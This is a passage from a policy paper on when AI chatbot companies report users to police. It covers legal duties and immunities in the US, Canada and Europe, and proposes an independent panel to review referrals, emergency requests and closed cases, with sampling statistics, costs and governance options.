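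The case for applying *Tarasoff* to AI companies is that they invite people to confide in them, employ trained staff to judge how dangerous users are, and can act on what they learn. The case against is that a therapist knows the patient and has a professional standard for assessing violence, while a company's reviewer has read only one alarming conversation from a stranger.

In a similar American case, a woman sued Internet Brands, the owner of a networking site for models, alleging that it knew two men were using such sites to lure women to fake auditions and rape them, and had not warned its members. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that immunity for users' posts did not block the claim, but the trial court then dismissed it because the company had no special relationship with her. A stranger attacked by a chatbot user has an even more distant connection to the chatbot company.

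A Canadian court might reason from alcohol cases. Canada's Supreme Court has held that a bar can be liable to people whom a drunk customer injures on the road, but that the host of a private party generally is not, partly because a bar profits from its customers and can watch how much they drink. OpenAI also earns money from its users and monitors them, so it seems more like a bar than a party host, though drunkenness is far easier to recognize than plans for a massacre.

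A duty to disclose can also backfire. Griffin Edwards compared American states in a 2014 study and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The differences between states could have other causes. People could stop confiding in chatbots if AI companies had a similar duty.

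The table compares these tests with one from another Canadian case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), which decided when the risk to the public outweighs the confidentiality of what a client tells a lawyer or an expert the lawyer has hired.

| Rule | What triggers it | Must the danger be imminent? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own threshold | Credible risk of harm to others | Yes | The company says it notifies the police |
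| US Stored Communications Act | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving death or serious injury | Not in those words, but disclosure must be urgent | Permits disclosure |
| Guidelines under Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | No | Company "should" notify; not binding |
| Article 18, Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | No | Hosting service must report |
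| California statute on therapists | Serious threat against an identifiable victim | No | Therapist may be liable, but is safe after trying to warn the victim and police |
| *Smith v. Jones*, Canada | Clear risk of serious harm to an identifiable person or group | Yes | Permits disclosure |

Lawsuits are an unreliable form of review. They take years, begin only after an attack, and often end without a finding. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms, several families' suits over harm to teenagers. Many of these suits also use "failure to warn" in a different sense, that the company didn't tell its users the product could be dangerous. Adam Raine's parents made such a claim after he took his own life, although their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. State attorneys general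 usually rely on consumer protection law, which is better suited to judging what a company tells its customers than whether it should have called the police about one of them. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI could still reveal what the company's software flagged before the university shooting.

### Suing over a wrongful referral

No user whom OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have reported seems to have sued. Such a case would be difficult, because the company could rely on the good-faith defence in the Stored Communications Act, and a separate statute protects companies that report child abuse material unless they acted recklessly or with intent to harm. The San Francisco father whom Google reported over photographs taken for a doctor consulted a lawyer and decided that a lawsuit wasn't worth the $7,000 it would cost.

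California, where both AI companies are based, has given especially strong protection to people who call the police. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004), a bank suspected that a customer's cheque was counterfeit and called the police, who handcuffed her. The cheque was genuine. The state's highest court ruled that she could not sue over what the bank had told the police, even if it had acted maliciously. Since 2021 the law has withdrawn this protection from anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a false report. A company that passes on a user's actual words would rarely be making such a report, though it might come closer if it left out the chatbot's replies.

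Canadian law gives people more recourse, because they can complain to the Privacy Commissioner and then ask the Federal Court for damages. The sums are small. In 2010 the court awarded C$5,000 to a man who had lost a loan because a credit agency mixed up his records with someone else's.

The effect on a company that cares only about legal costs is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that staying silent about a user leads to an attack for which the company has to pay, *A* the cost of that attack to the company, and *W* the cost of a wrongful referral. Calling the police is cheaper whenever

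*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which means whenever *p* is greater than *W* / (*A* + *W*). If an attack would cost the company $50 million and a wrongful referral $5,000, it should report anyone with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of carrying out such an attack. If *W* is zero, as American immunity nearly makes it, it should report everyone with any chance at all.

OpenAI's 200 or so referrals a quarter show that companies don't behave this way, at least so far. Reviewers cost money, users dislike surveillance, and many of the people who make these decisions presumably don't want to send armed officers to a harmless person's home. But the law does almost nothing to encourage this restraint. Raising *W* to $50,000 would move the break-even point only to about one in 1,000. Damages would have to be enormous to balance the incentives, and would then probably deter companies from making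 referrals that save lives.

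## A design for reviewing individual decisions

A claim for damages reaches a court years after the police visit or attack that prompted it, if it gets there at all. An outside panel that read companies' decisions within days could correct some of them in time to matter. No AI company has announced such a panel, so the procedure proposed here is based on the record of judges, inspectors, tribunals and company-funded boards. Its deadlines and sample sizes are judgements, and a trial run would probably change several of them.

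Published proposals cover part of this design. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) proposes a US law requiring companies to report serious threats to a tipline, which would consult experts on whether to tell the police. Diab's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* argues against a legal duty and favors voluntary standards that companies work out with police and mental health professionals. Neither paper sets a deadline for reviewers or explains how to find mistakes among the conversations that a company closed.

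The right form of review depends on how long a decision can wait and whether anyone outside the company has already looked at it.

| Decision | Form of review | Test | Reviewer's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral that can wait | Prior approval | Does the company have a legal ground, and does the conversation meet its threshold? | Two working days |
| Urgent referral | Review of every case afterwards | On what staff knew then, was the referral justified, complete and prompt? | Three working days |
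| Compelled disclosure | Routine inspection | Did the company release only what the document covered? | Every three months |
| Emergency request | Review of every case afterwards | Was the officer genuine and the emergency plausible? | One week |
| Closed case | Sampling, plus every disputed case | Should the company have told the police? | One week if staff disagreed, otherwise every three months |

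### Referrals that can wait

Few of OpenAI's referrals could wait for prior approval, so requiring it would matter more for Anthropic, whose privacy policy does not limit disclosures to imminent dangers. The requirement would also cover old cases that a company reviews again and decides to report.

The company would decide for itself whether a case is urgent, because someone might die if a panel held up an emergency call. Companies could abuse this by calling everything urgent, but the panel could check such claims against how quickly the company acted. If Anthropic's staff had read the San Francisco man's messages on the Friday and still waited until Tuesday to call the police, they would have had time to ask the panel first.

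When a case is not urgent, the company sends the panel its proposed report and the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies. It also names the agency that would receive the report, states the legal ground for disclosure, and attaches the notes of every employee who read the conversation. Two panel members read the file separately. A third argues the user's side, because approvers who hear only one side seldom refuse. The panel can approve part of a report, as the American secret court and Canada's commissioner do.

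If the panel doesn't answer within two working days, the company may go ahead, and the panel reviews the case afterwards, along with the urgent ones. Without that rule, an overloaded panel would cause missed referrals. The panel should publish how often it misses the deadline, or it will have little reason to meet it.

Prior approval is awkward under American law. The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception covers only dangers that cannot wait, so a company that has waited two days for permission has weakened its claim to the exception. The panel's approval can't supply a legal ground that the company lacks. For American users, prior approval would therefore probably apply only where the company has another legal ground, such as the user's consent, and the panel should refuse any report for which the company can name none.

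### Urgent referrals

OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, or about 15 a week. If three people each spent two hours on every referral, the reading would take about 92 hours a week, which is less than three full-time jobs. One small panel could therefore read them all without sampling. The panel could work normal office hours because the police would already have each report before the review began.

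Within a day of calling the police, the company files the full conversation, exactly what it sent and to whom. It also files when the software flagged the conversation, when a person first read it and when someone called the police. It includes the reasons staff wrote down before the call, because reasons written afterwards tend to make a decision look better justified. If the user threatened the company's own staff, as in the San Francisco and Namyangju cases, the company marks the case and the panel reads it before others.

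The panel then decides separately whether the referral was reasonable given what the staff knew and whether the panel still believes what the company told the police. A reasonable referral can concern somebody harmless, since a careful staff member may have to believe a man who claims to own a rifle and names a target. The panel judges accuracy as well as fault because a false report could otherwise stay in police files when nobody was to blame for it. Judging accuracy alone would punish companies for reasonable mistakes.

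British law gives a judge three working days to confirm an urgent interception warrant, and American law allows seven days for emergency intelligence surveillance. The shorter period suits referrals better because police often act quickly. Brazilian officers arrested the farmer three days after they received OpenAI's report. Korean officers reached the man in Namyangju eight days after he wrote his message, so a finding on the third working day could have reached them before they set out.

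When the panel finds a mistake, it can require several remedies:

- **Correction.** The company sends the police whatever it left out, or tells them which part of its report was wrong.
- **Withdrawal.** The company tells every recipient that it no longer stands by the report, and asks them to delete it.
- **Notice.** The company tells the user what it disclosed and what the panel found, after a delay if an investigation requires one.
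- **Restoration.** The company reopens the account if it closed it only because of the mistaken threat.

A correction has to reach everyone who received the data, which passed through three agencies in the Brazilian case. The GDPR already requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The police don't have to delete the data, though.

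Diab points out that professionals assess a threat by looking at a person's intent, capability and inclination, while a chatbot company has only fragments of text. The panel would have the same fragments, so it could judge fairly well whether staff read the conversation sensibly, but not whether the user was dangerous. To learn that, it would have to ask the police what they found, perhaps 90 days after each referral, and accept that some forces won't reply.

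A panel that reads 15 similar files a week could easily start rubber-stamping them, and its approval rate wouldn't show whether it had. An independent tester could check by mixing invented referrals with known faults into the real ones. If the panel caught 18 out of 20, its true rate of catching such faults would probably lie between 68% and 99%. That range is wide, but the test would measure the panel's attention directly.

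### Compelled disclosures and emergency requests

A judge has usually approved a demand for the contents of conversations, so reviewing the warrant again would add little. An inspector would do better to check how the company responded to the warrant. The company might have taken data from the wrong account, released more than the warrant covered, or forgotten to tell the user after a gag order expired.

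OpenAI received 794 requests of all kinds in the first half of 2026, or about 30 a week. At 20 minutes each, one inspector could check them all in about ten hours a week. The number of requests grew elevenfold in 18 months, however, so checking every one may not remain practical. An inspector who had to sample would want to read all the content requests and only some of the rest.

The inspector should count accounts as well as requests, because a mistake in one request can expose several people. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed non-content data in response to 146 requests, and those disclosures covered 307 accounts.

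Every three months the company files a log that includes, for each request, the legal document, the accounts, the data it released and the date it told the user. The inspector checks each entry against the legal document and the company's policy. OpenAI, for example, promises to comply only with legal process that is "consistent with international human rights laws, principles, and norms". Nobody outside the company now checks whether it keeps that promise, which matters most when a foreign government demands data, because an American judge may never have seen the demand. If the company released too much, it asks the agency to delete the excess data, informs the court that issued the warrant, and tells the user as soon as the law allows.

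Emergency requests need closer attention because no judge has seen them. OpenAI received 28 in six months, about one a week, so the panel could read them all, including those the company refused. The company files the officer's explanation and a note of how it confirmed the officer's identity, for example by calling a number it had looked up itself. If a request turns out to be forged, the company should tell the user at once, since the user is the victim and may be in danger.

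### Closed cases

A closed case leaves no report to correct, so the panel has to go looking for mistakes. Suppose that it reads *n* closed cases at random and finds no missed referral. If the true share of missed referrals is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

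If the panel finds no errors in 300 cases, the error rate is probably below 1%. But at a company that closes 20,000 cases in six months, a 1% error rate would still affect 200 people, half as many as the 400 or so it refers. Showing that the rate is probably below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, drawn from a very large pool. In a pool of 20,000, the panel would have to read more than three quarters of the files.

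The panel can do much better by focusing on the cases closest to the threshold. The figures in this example are invented and are based on the assumption that most missed referrals are cases the staff found difficult.

| Type of closed case | Cases | Missed referrals among them | Cases the panel reads | Missed referrals it finds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff disagreed, or investigated in depth and did not refer | 500 | 24 | 500 | 24 |
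| Account banned for violence, without disagreement | 2,500 | 12 | 500 | 2.4 |
| Dismissed as low risk | 17,000 | 4 | 300 | 0.1 |
| All closed cases | 20,000 | 40 | 1,300 | about 26 |

In a purely random sample of 1,300, the panel would find two or three of the 40 missed referrals. If the assumption is wrong and missed referrals are spread evenly, it would find about as many in the concentrated sample, so it loses little by trying it. The panel would review 50 files a week, which takes about 17 hours at 20 minutes each. To estimate the total, it has to weight the results, counting each missed referral it finds among the banned accounts as five.

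The random check of 300 dismissed cases is also needed because the company decides which cases count as low risk and could otherwise put awkward ones in that group. Even if all 300 files were clean, there could still be about 170 missed referrals among the 17,000, so the check would expose a widespread fault but probably miss a rare one.

Some flagged conversations may never become closed cases because nobody reads them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages. OpenAI also lets reviewers "deprioritize" a case, which may or may not count as closing it. The company should report the number of unread conversations and the age of the oldest. Each quarter, its own staff should read a random few hundred of them and give the panel the results, so that no outsider is the first person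 to read a private chat.

The panel needs the whole conversation, the reviewers' notes and the decision for each case it samples. The company can replace names and places with consistent labels, such as "coworker A", because a reader can usually recognise a threat without knowing whom it concerns. The company restores the details only if the panel thinks the police should hear about the case. The design requires the company to keep the files, probably for a year, and reviewers to write a reason every time they close a case.

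People outside the company can point to cases that a sample would miss. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped a man stalk her. OpenAI's software had flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons", and the company suspended his subscription, then restored it after a human review. She then reported him. OpenAI called the situation "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, never followed up. By January 2026 police had arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats. No court has tested her account yet, but when someone reports that a user is threatening them, and the company has already flagged and cleared that user, the file should go to the panel within a week.

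### Which test the panel applies

The panel would start from the company's own threshold, because staff can't fairly be blamed for breaking a rule they were never given. A legal minimum might not change the test much. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told reporters after Tumbler Ridge that a federal standard would probably not differ greatly from the policy OpenAI said it had in place (Lethbridge Herald, 2026).

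A panel that checked only whether the company followed its own rule would approve every correct application of a bad rule. It must therefore also ask whether a careful reader with the same information would have told the police. If so, and the case fell below the company's threshold for disclosure, the threshold is at fault. The panel reports that publicly, and the company has to reply within a fixed period, as Meta must when its Oversight Board makes a recommendation.

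Randomly sampled cases suit this question better than famous ones. When the panel reads a sampled file, nobody knows what the user will do next, so hindsight can't bias the panel's judgement as it can in an inquiry after a shooting.

If the panel finds a missed referral, the remedy is to consider making it late. The company first rereads the user's recent activity. If the danger looks imminent, staff phone the police immediately. Otherwise, the case goes through prior approval. Some cases will be too old to act on. A referral that sends officers to someone's home over a rant from ten months ago, with no sign of trouble since, could itself be wrongful. If the company banned the user, it may have no recent activity to reread, and the panel would have to decide how much weight to give the old conversation.

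Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that Canada's AI minister wanted a broader review, in which the company would look again at every message it had flagged in the past year. At the rate in the example, a company would have 40,000 closed cases a year, and rereading them at ten minutes each would take nearly 6,700 hours, or about a year's work for four people. A large company could do that once. The outside panel would then use its sample to check whether the company had done it properly.

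### What the panel would have changed

The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account would have been among the panel's first cases. About a dozen OpenAI employees had read the conversations, and the company's leaders overruled those who recommended contacting the police, according to The Next Web (2026). Under this design, a disagreement of that kind sends a closed case to the panel within a week, so the panel would have received this one at least seven months before the shooting.

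The panel might still have agreed with the leaders, and that may have been the correct finding under the rule at the time. But asking the question about the careful reader would have given the dissenting employees a second hearing, and it could have revealed in 2025 that the rule was too narrow.

A late referral would have reached police who knew things that OpenAI did not. Diab notes that officers had made several mental health calls to the home, that doctors had hospitalised the attacker involuntarily more than once, and that police had seized guns from the household and later returned them to their lawful owner. A report about violent fantasies could have meant much more to those officers than it did to the company. But they already had most of the warning signs, and nobody can know whether one more would have changed what they did. The panel would have missed the second ChatGPT account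 because OpenAI hadn't connected it with the banned user and had no file to send.

The panel would probably have upheld Anthropic's referral of the Florida woman who threatened a sheriff's office, because she named a target and then mentioned a new gun. The panel's record of when Anthropic's staff read the messages and made the call could have helped her lawyer, but the panel could not have prevented the felony charge, which was up to prosecutors.

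She claimed that she used Claude as a diary. Her earlier conversations might show that she often wrote such things without meaning them, or they might make the threat look worse. Sending them all to the sheriff would expose far more of her life than the original report did. Once she had a lawyer, it would have been sensible for the company to offer the material to the defence and let her decide whether to disclose it. American law permits this because users can consent to the disclosure of their own messages.

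The panel would have made the most difference in Brazil. By comparing what OpenAI sent with the full conversation, it would have noticed that ChatGPT's replies were missing, and it could have required the company to send them within days. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, so a judge could still have taken the replies into account. He might not have been freed any sooner, though, because the police were waiting for other evidence, some of it from his phone.

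The panel would also have used the log to check whether OpenAI's software first flagged the farmer in the last week of his messages or whether a flag sat unread for most of the two months.

Some referrals would gain nothing from the process. In the case of the Florida man who bought three guns and threatened his ex-girlfriend, the panel would have taken six hours to reach the same decision as OpenAI. He had told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, Asia Business Daily reported.

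### Cheaper and faster alternatives

A full outside panel competes with several simpler arrangements.

| Option | Speed | Errors it can catch | Privacy cost | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures only | Months | No individual errors, only odd changes in totals | Almost none | Very low |
| Advisers inside the company | Hours, before the call | Misjudged cases of either kind, if staff show them to the advisers | Low, as no data leaves the company | Low |
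| Intermediary body | Hours if it works day and night, otherwise days | Weak reports, before police see them; no closed cases unless companies must send them | High if companies send everything their software flags | High |
| Full outside panel | Days, usually after the call | Wrongful, incomplete and late referrals, and some missed ones | Moderate, as outsiders read some conversations that the police never saw | Moderate |

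Publishing figures comes closest to what OpenAI has already promised with its Community Safety Report. Michael Geist, who argues for a law centred on transparency, takes a similar approach. Figures are useful under any design, and a panel's findings would make them far more informative, but publishing them can't get a mistaken report withdrawn.

Advisers inside the company are the cheapest way to improve decisions before the police are involved. Diab favors roughly this approach. He wants more mental health and police expertise in the companies' own protocols and doubts that a legal duty would help. But a company's leaders are free to ignore good advice, as Tumbler Ridge shows. An outside panel could work alongside the advisers and see each case in which the company had rejected their recommendation.

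The intermediary has more published support. Van Dort's tipline is one version, and Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon's independent body of professionals is another. Its main advantage over a panel working afterwards is that it can stop a weak report before officers visit anyone. Van Dort also argues that it would relieve companies of stressful decisions and possible liability.

But experts who decided not to report a future attacker would face the same public anger as a company, so they would have the same reason to report doubtful cases. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where no clear and imminent threat exists, though she expects independent experts to handle them better than companies do.

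Van Dort suggests requiring companies to send content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat. Software flags far more conversations than staff would refer, so a public body could end up holding the private chats of many thousands of harmless people. Her model is the CyberTipline, and she describes the law behind it as requiring companies to send the complete communication. But the statute leaves most of a report's contents to the company's discretion, so copying it would not prevent another disclosure of half a conversation, like the one in Brazil.

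Diab objects more broadly that a triage agency would still depend on companies continuously scanning private speech. The outside panel would too. People who stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear a police report may not be reassured if a panel also reads what they wrote.

The two designs differ most in staffing. An intermediary between a company and the police has to respond at any hour. Keeping one person on duty all week takes 168 hours, or nearly five full-time jobs, and having two on duty at all times would be sensible. The panel would spend about 120 hours a week reading referrals, closed cases and government requests, which is between three and four full-time jobs. With lawyers, technicians and managers, it might employ ten people. At $250,000 each, a guess that includes overheads, the panel would cost $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 for each of OpenAI's referrals.

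The panel is cheaper than an intermediary only while referrals are rare. An intermediary with two people on duty around the clock has 336 staff hours a week, enough to give six hours to each of 56 cases. That is about 730 referrals a quarter, between three and four times OpenAI's present number. At that volume the intermediary would cost no more than a panel reading the same referrals, and it would spare some people a needless visit. Several companies sharing one body might reach that number soon, and a legal duty to report would probably take them past it within a year. Somebody would still have to sample the closed cases.

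## Who would run the review, with what powers

The review panel could be part of a new public body, an existing privacy or surveillance commissioner's office, a body funded by an industry levy, or a board that AI companies set up by contract. The choice affects who could remove a reviewer they disliked and whether the reviewer could lawfully read users' conversations.

| Model | Nearest example | Appointment and removal | Who pays | What staff know best | Access to conversations and closed cases |
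|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New public body | Canada's proposed Digital Safety Commission | Cabinet appoints, and can remove only for cause | Taxpayers, and companies if cabinet decides to charge them | Online safety | Wide on paper, but US law may block it |
| Existing commissioner | Canada's Privacy Commissioner; Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Government appoints; removal normally takes a vote of both houses | Taxpayers | Data protection, or police methods | Privacy: how companies use data. Surveillance: mainly public bodies' files |
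| Levy-funded body | The US audit regulator | A government agency appoints and can remove | Companies, because the law makes them | Whatever specialism the levy buys | Whatever the statute grants |
| Contractual board | Meta's Oversight Board | Whatever the contract says | Companies, for as long as they agree to | Whatever the board recruits | Wide if users consent, but a company can stall |

A levy is only a way of paying, so a legislature could combine it with either kind of public body.

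### Appointment and removal

Canada's Bill C-34, as published by the House of Commons, would let cabinet remove members of the Digital Safety Commission only for cause. A new government therefore could not remove them as easily as the Trump administration removed members of the American privacy board. But members would serve for up to five years and cabinet could renew their terms, so a member who wanted a second term would have a reason to please ministers. A single longer term would avoid this.

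The start-up rule is more worrying because, until the chair and two other members are in office, the chair alone holds all the Commission's powers, apparently including the power to write the guidelines on when companies should notify the police. Schuler reports that the digital rights group OpenMedia asked MPs in November to require a full quorum first and to let all parties vet nominees. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, complains that ministers answered questions about standards by pointing to the regulator that would later set them.

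Canada's Privacy Commissioner has stronger protection, because both houses of Parliament confirm the appointment and the commissioner reports directly to them. Bill C-36 would move private-sector privacy from this office to the new Commission, which Geist (2026) calls a serious downgrade in *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator*. He found no comparable democracy that gives one body both jobs. Britain and Australia each keep two regulators that coordinate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted the transfer and welcomed the bill's stronger enforcement powers.

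If the merger goes ahead, the Commission will have its own privacy commissioner and privacy division, according to *Canada's New Privacy Regulator*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. That division could judge wrongful referrals while other members judged missed ones, and the guidelines could need approval from both groups. Otherwise, the members who urged companies to report more would also judge whether the resulting referrals were wrongful.

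Another option is to leave the job with existing regulators. Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media and technology at McGill University, told MPs that he expected AI safety powers to sit in several bodies, each close to the sector it oversees (openparliament.ca). In Britain, Open Rights Group wants a new AI watchdog that is independent of government and industry, accountable to Parliament and able to require audits (MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026)).

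Protected tenure is hardest to arrange in the United States, where the Supreme Court's June ruling lets presidents dismiss the members of independent agencies. That ruling concerns the president, so states have more freedom. At California's privacy agency, for example, four different officials or bodies appoint the five board members and can dismiss their own appointees at will, so no single politician can replace the whole board. A board set up by contract can protect its members more by giving them one fixed term and leaving any dismissal to an outside arbitrator.

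### Who pays

Britain has just started charging online companies for the cost of regulating them. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains how the communications regulator does it:

company's fee = its revenue × (regulator's cost ÷ total revenue of all the companies that pay)

Ofcom charges companies with at least £250 million in worldwide revenue connected with the services it regulates, unless less than £10 million of that comes from Britain. More than 40 companies notified it that they were liable, and it sent the first invoices in October 2026. It can't collect more than its costs, and it carries any surplus into the next year.

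Ofcom had indicated that Online Safety Act fees would be 0.02% to 0.03% of revenue, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026). At that rate, a hypothetical chatbot company with $20 billion of revenue would pay $4 million to $6 million a year. That is more than the $2.5 million a panel for OpenAI's cases might cost, so money is not a serious obstacle.

Revenue is a better basis for the panel's fees than the number of cases. If the panel charged for each referral, the company would pay about $3,000 every time it called the police. If it charged for closed cases, the company would save money by having its staff read fewer flagged conversations.

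A voluntary levy can collapse if one company leaves. Two companies with revenues of $20 billion and $5 billion, splitting the $2.5 million in proportion to revenue, would pay $2 million and $500,000. If the larger one left, the smaller would owe the whole amount and would probably leave too. Paying into a trust in advance delays this problem by a few years, as Meta's Oversight Board has found.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, is perhaps the closest precedent for a body that inspects private files and is funded by a compulsory levy. Its inspectors read a selection of the files behind company audits. The levy falls mainly on listed companies, so an audit firm can't punish a harsh inspection by withholding payment. But the levy did not protect the board's chair, who resigned in 2025 at the request of the chairman of the Securities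 and Exchange Commission, which appoints the board's members.

Bill C-34 allows cabinet to charge companies for the Commission's costs but doesn't require it to. OpenMedia told MPs that the Commission would have less financial independence than Canada's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which relies mostly on fees.

### Who may read the chats

Canadians might trust a public reviewer more than a corporate one. Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, cites a survey in which 40% of respondents believed that businesses respected their privacy rights and 62% believed that the government did.

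American law favours the corporate model. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it restricts what a company may show reviewers as well as police. The simplest exception is the user's consent, which a company could seek by stating clearly in its terms that independent reviewers may read flagged conversations. A court might not accept consent based on a line in the small print.

A government agency would face a further obstacle, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government generally needs a warrant to make a provider hand over a customer's emails. An agency could hardly get a warrant for a random sample of closed cases, since most of them give no reason to suspect a crime. Courts treat some regulatory inspections more leniently, but in 2015 the Supreme Court still struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest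 registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker first.

In the United States, the contractual board is the least independent option but probably has the best access. That is a good reason to start with one there, but not for Canada or Europe to copy it.

As another safeguard, the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner has proposed a bill that would require a judge rather than a government body to decide on access to personal information. That suits a single demand for one person's chats, but a judge asked to approve 1,300 closed cases at once would have little information to base a decision on.

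### Three countries, one referral

*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to Canadian ministers, lists cross-border referrals among the practices that a Canadian regulator would already have known about, had one existed. These referrals are hard to review because no reviewer can see a whole case. In the Namyangju case, an American reviewer could have read Anthropic's file and a Korean one could have examined the police, but neither could have checked what the FBI added or left out in between.

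Intelligence oversight bodies also have trouble working together across borders. Bodies from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each investigated how their own country's services exchanged data about foreign fighters. In 2018 they jointly reported that secrecy laws had kept them from discussing the substance of their investigations with one another.

The harm can be severe. In 2002 American officials sent Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry found in 2006 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had given the Americans inaccurate information about him without the usual written conditions on its use, and that the Americans had very likely relied on it.

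The most workable rule for AI companies is for one reviewer, attached to the company, to take the whole case wherever the user lives, because the company holds the conversation and the staff's notes. The user's national data protection authority could forward complaints and receive the findings. Each referral abroad should carry written conditions that the recipient use the report only to protect life, ask before passing it on, and say what happened. These conditions wouldn't bind the FBI, but they would give the reviewer a standard to check against.

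The reviewer also has to consider what the receiving country punishes. A threat to bomb a building is a crime nearly everywhere, but an insult to a king or a religion is a crime in some countries and protected speech in others. A company should need approval before it sends a conversation to a government likely to punish the opinions in it, unless someone's life is in immediate danger.

A regulator's demands can also conflict with foreign law. If Canada's Commission demanded chats that OpenAI stores in the United States, the company could face Canadian penalties if it refused and breach the Stored Communications Act if it complied. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that lift this bar for orders in serious criminal cases, but they don't cover a regulator's inspection. The easiest solution would again be to get users' consent in the terms of service.

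### What the reviewer may publish

Bill C-34 bans publishing the circumstances of police notifications, both in companies' safety plans and in the Commission's own reports, according to the House of Commons of Canada text. The ban has no end date and applies even if publication could not harm any investigation. It would apparently prohibit an anonymised account of a mistaken police visit five years earlier. For other details about notifications, the bill's test is whether disclosure could prejudice an investigation, and Parliament could apply that narrower test to the circumstances too.

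The bill's protection for chats is weak. The Commission must keep the conversations it receives confidential if the company has agreed with the user to treat them as confidential, so the protection depends on the company's terms. The Commission can also disclose confidential material if it decides this is in the public interest.

In the United States, a gag order can forbid a company from telling "any other person" that a warrant exists. That probably includes an outside inspector under contract. The company could ask the judge to make an exception. If the judge refuses, the inspector would have to wait until the order expires to check the company's response to that warrant.

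The American audit regulator keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for a year, and publishes them only if the firm has failed to fix the problem. A reviewer of referrals could do the same with faults in a company's software, because a dangerous user might exploit them. The delay makes less sense for wrongful referrals, where the person affected needs to know.

### Services with little to review

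Bill C-34 covers a chatbot only if it is publicly accessible, can simulate a sustained human relationship, and either has a significant number of users or appears on a list of smaller services that cabinet considers risky. A small companion app with many troubled users could remain outside the bill until something went wrong.

Small companies also lack the staff to make these decisions well. At a firm of ten people, the person who reads an alarming message may also handle billing. Expert advice before the firm decides whether to disclose would help it more than criticism afterwards, so a shared panel should offer both. Large companies could pay for the panel. Britain's technology secretary defended Ofcom's fee threshold under the Online Safety Act because it spares small services the fees (Kendall (2025), in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act fees threshold and exemptions*), though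 those services must still obey the Act.

External reviewers cannot oversee open-weight models, which anyone can download, when people run them on their own computers. No company sees those conversations, so there are no disclosure decisions to review. A company that runs such a model as a public chatbot can be reviewed like any other. Stricter monitoring of ChatGPT may push some dangerous users towards unmonitored models. Requiring developers to build reporting into downloadable models would put surveillance software on private computers, and a competent user could remove it.

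Business customers raise a different problem. OpenAI and Anthropic agree with some of them not to store conversations. When a small company builds an app on Claude, Anthropic's software may flag a message whose author Anthropic doesn't know, while the app's owner knows the account but never sees the flag. Their contract should say who reads flagged messages, who decides whether to call the police and who makes the call.

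Even if conversations are not stored, a reviewer can check referrals, because whoever reports a conversation must have a copy and can keep it. Conversations that should have been referred but weren't leave no such copy, so the reviewer could only test the software with invented threats.

### Employees who object

The OpenAI employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account would have taken a risk by going outside the company. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the law, and OpenAI broke no obvious law by staying silent. The state's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Britain's law would fit better, since it covers workers who reasonably believe that anyone's health or safety is in danger and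 that speaking up is in the public interest.

Under Bill C-34, an official who reveals the identity of an employee who asked for confidentiality faces a fine of up to C$5,000 for a first offence. The minister may still learn the name in some circumstances. The provision refers to an employee of the company, so it may not cover the contractors who often do this kind of work. The bill also does not appear to ban retaliation. In the EU, two of the three routes for reporting suspected AI Act breaches to the Commission's AI Office require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

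Keeping complaints confidential wouldn't protect employees much, because if a dozen people discuss a case and three want to call the police, their manager can guess who complained. The design sends every disputed case to the panel automatically, which is safer because nobody has to complain.

A manager could leave an employee's disagreement out of the notes, so employees need another way to reach the panel. They could send it only the case number, and the panel would request the file from the company, so employees would not have to take a private conversation outside the company. Staff who think the company was wrong to call the police should have the same right.

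### The case against a reviewer

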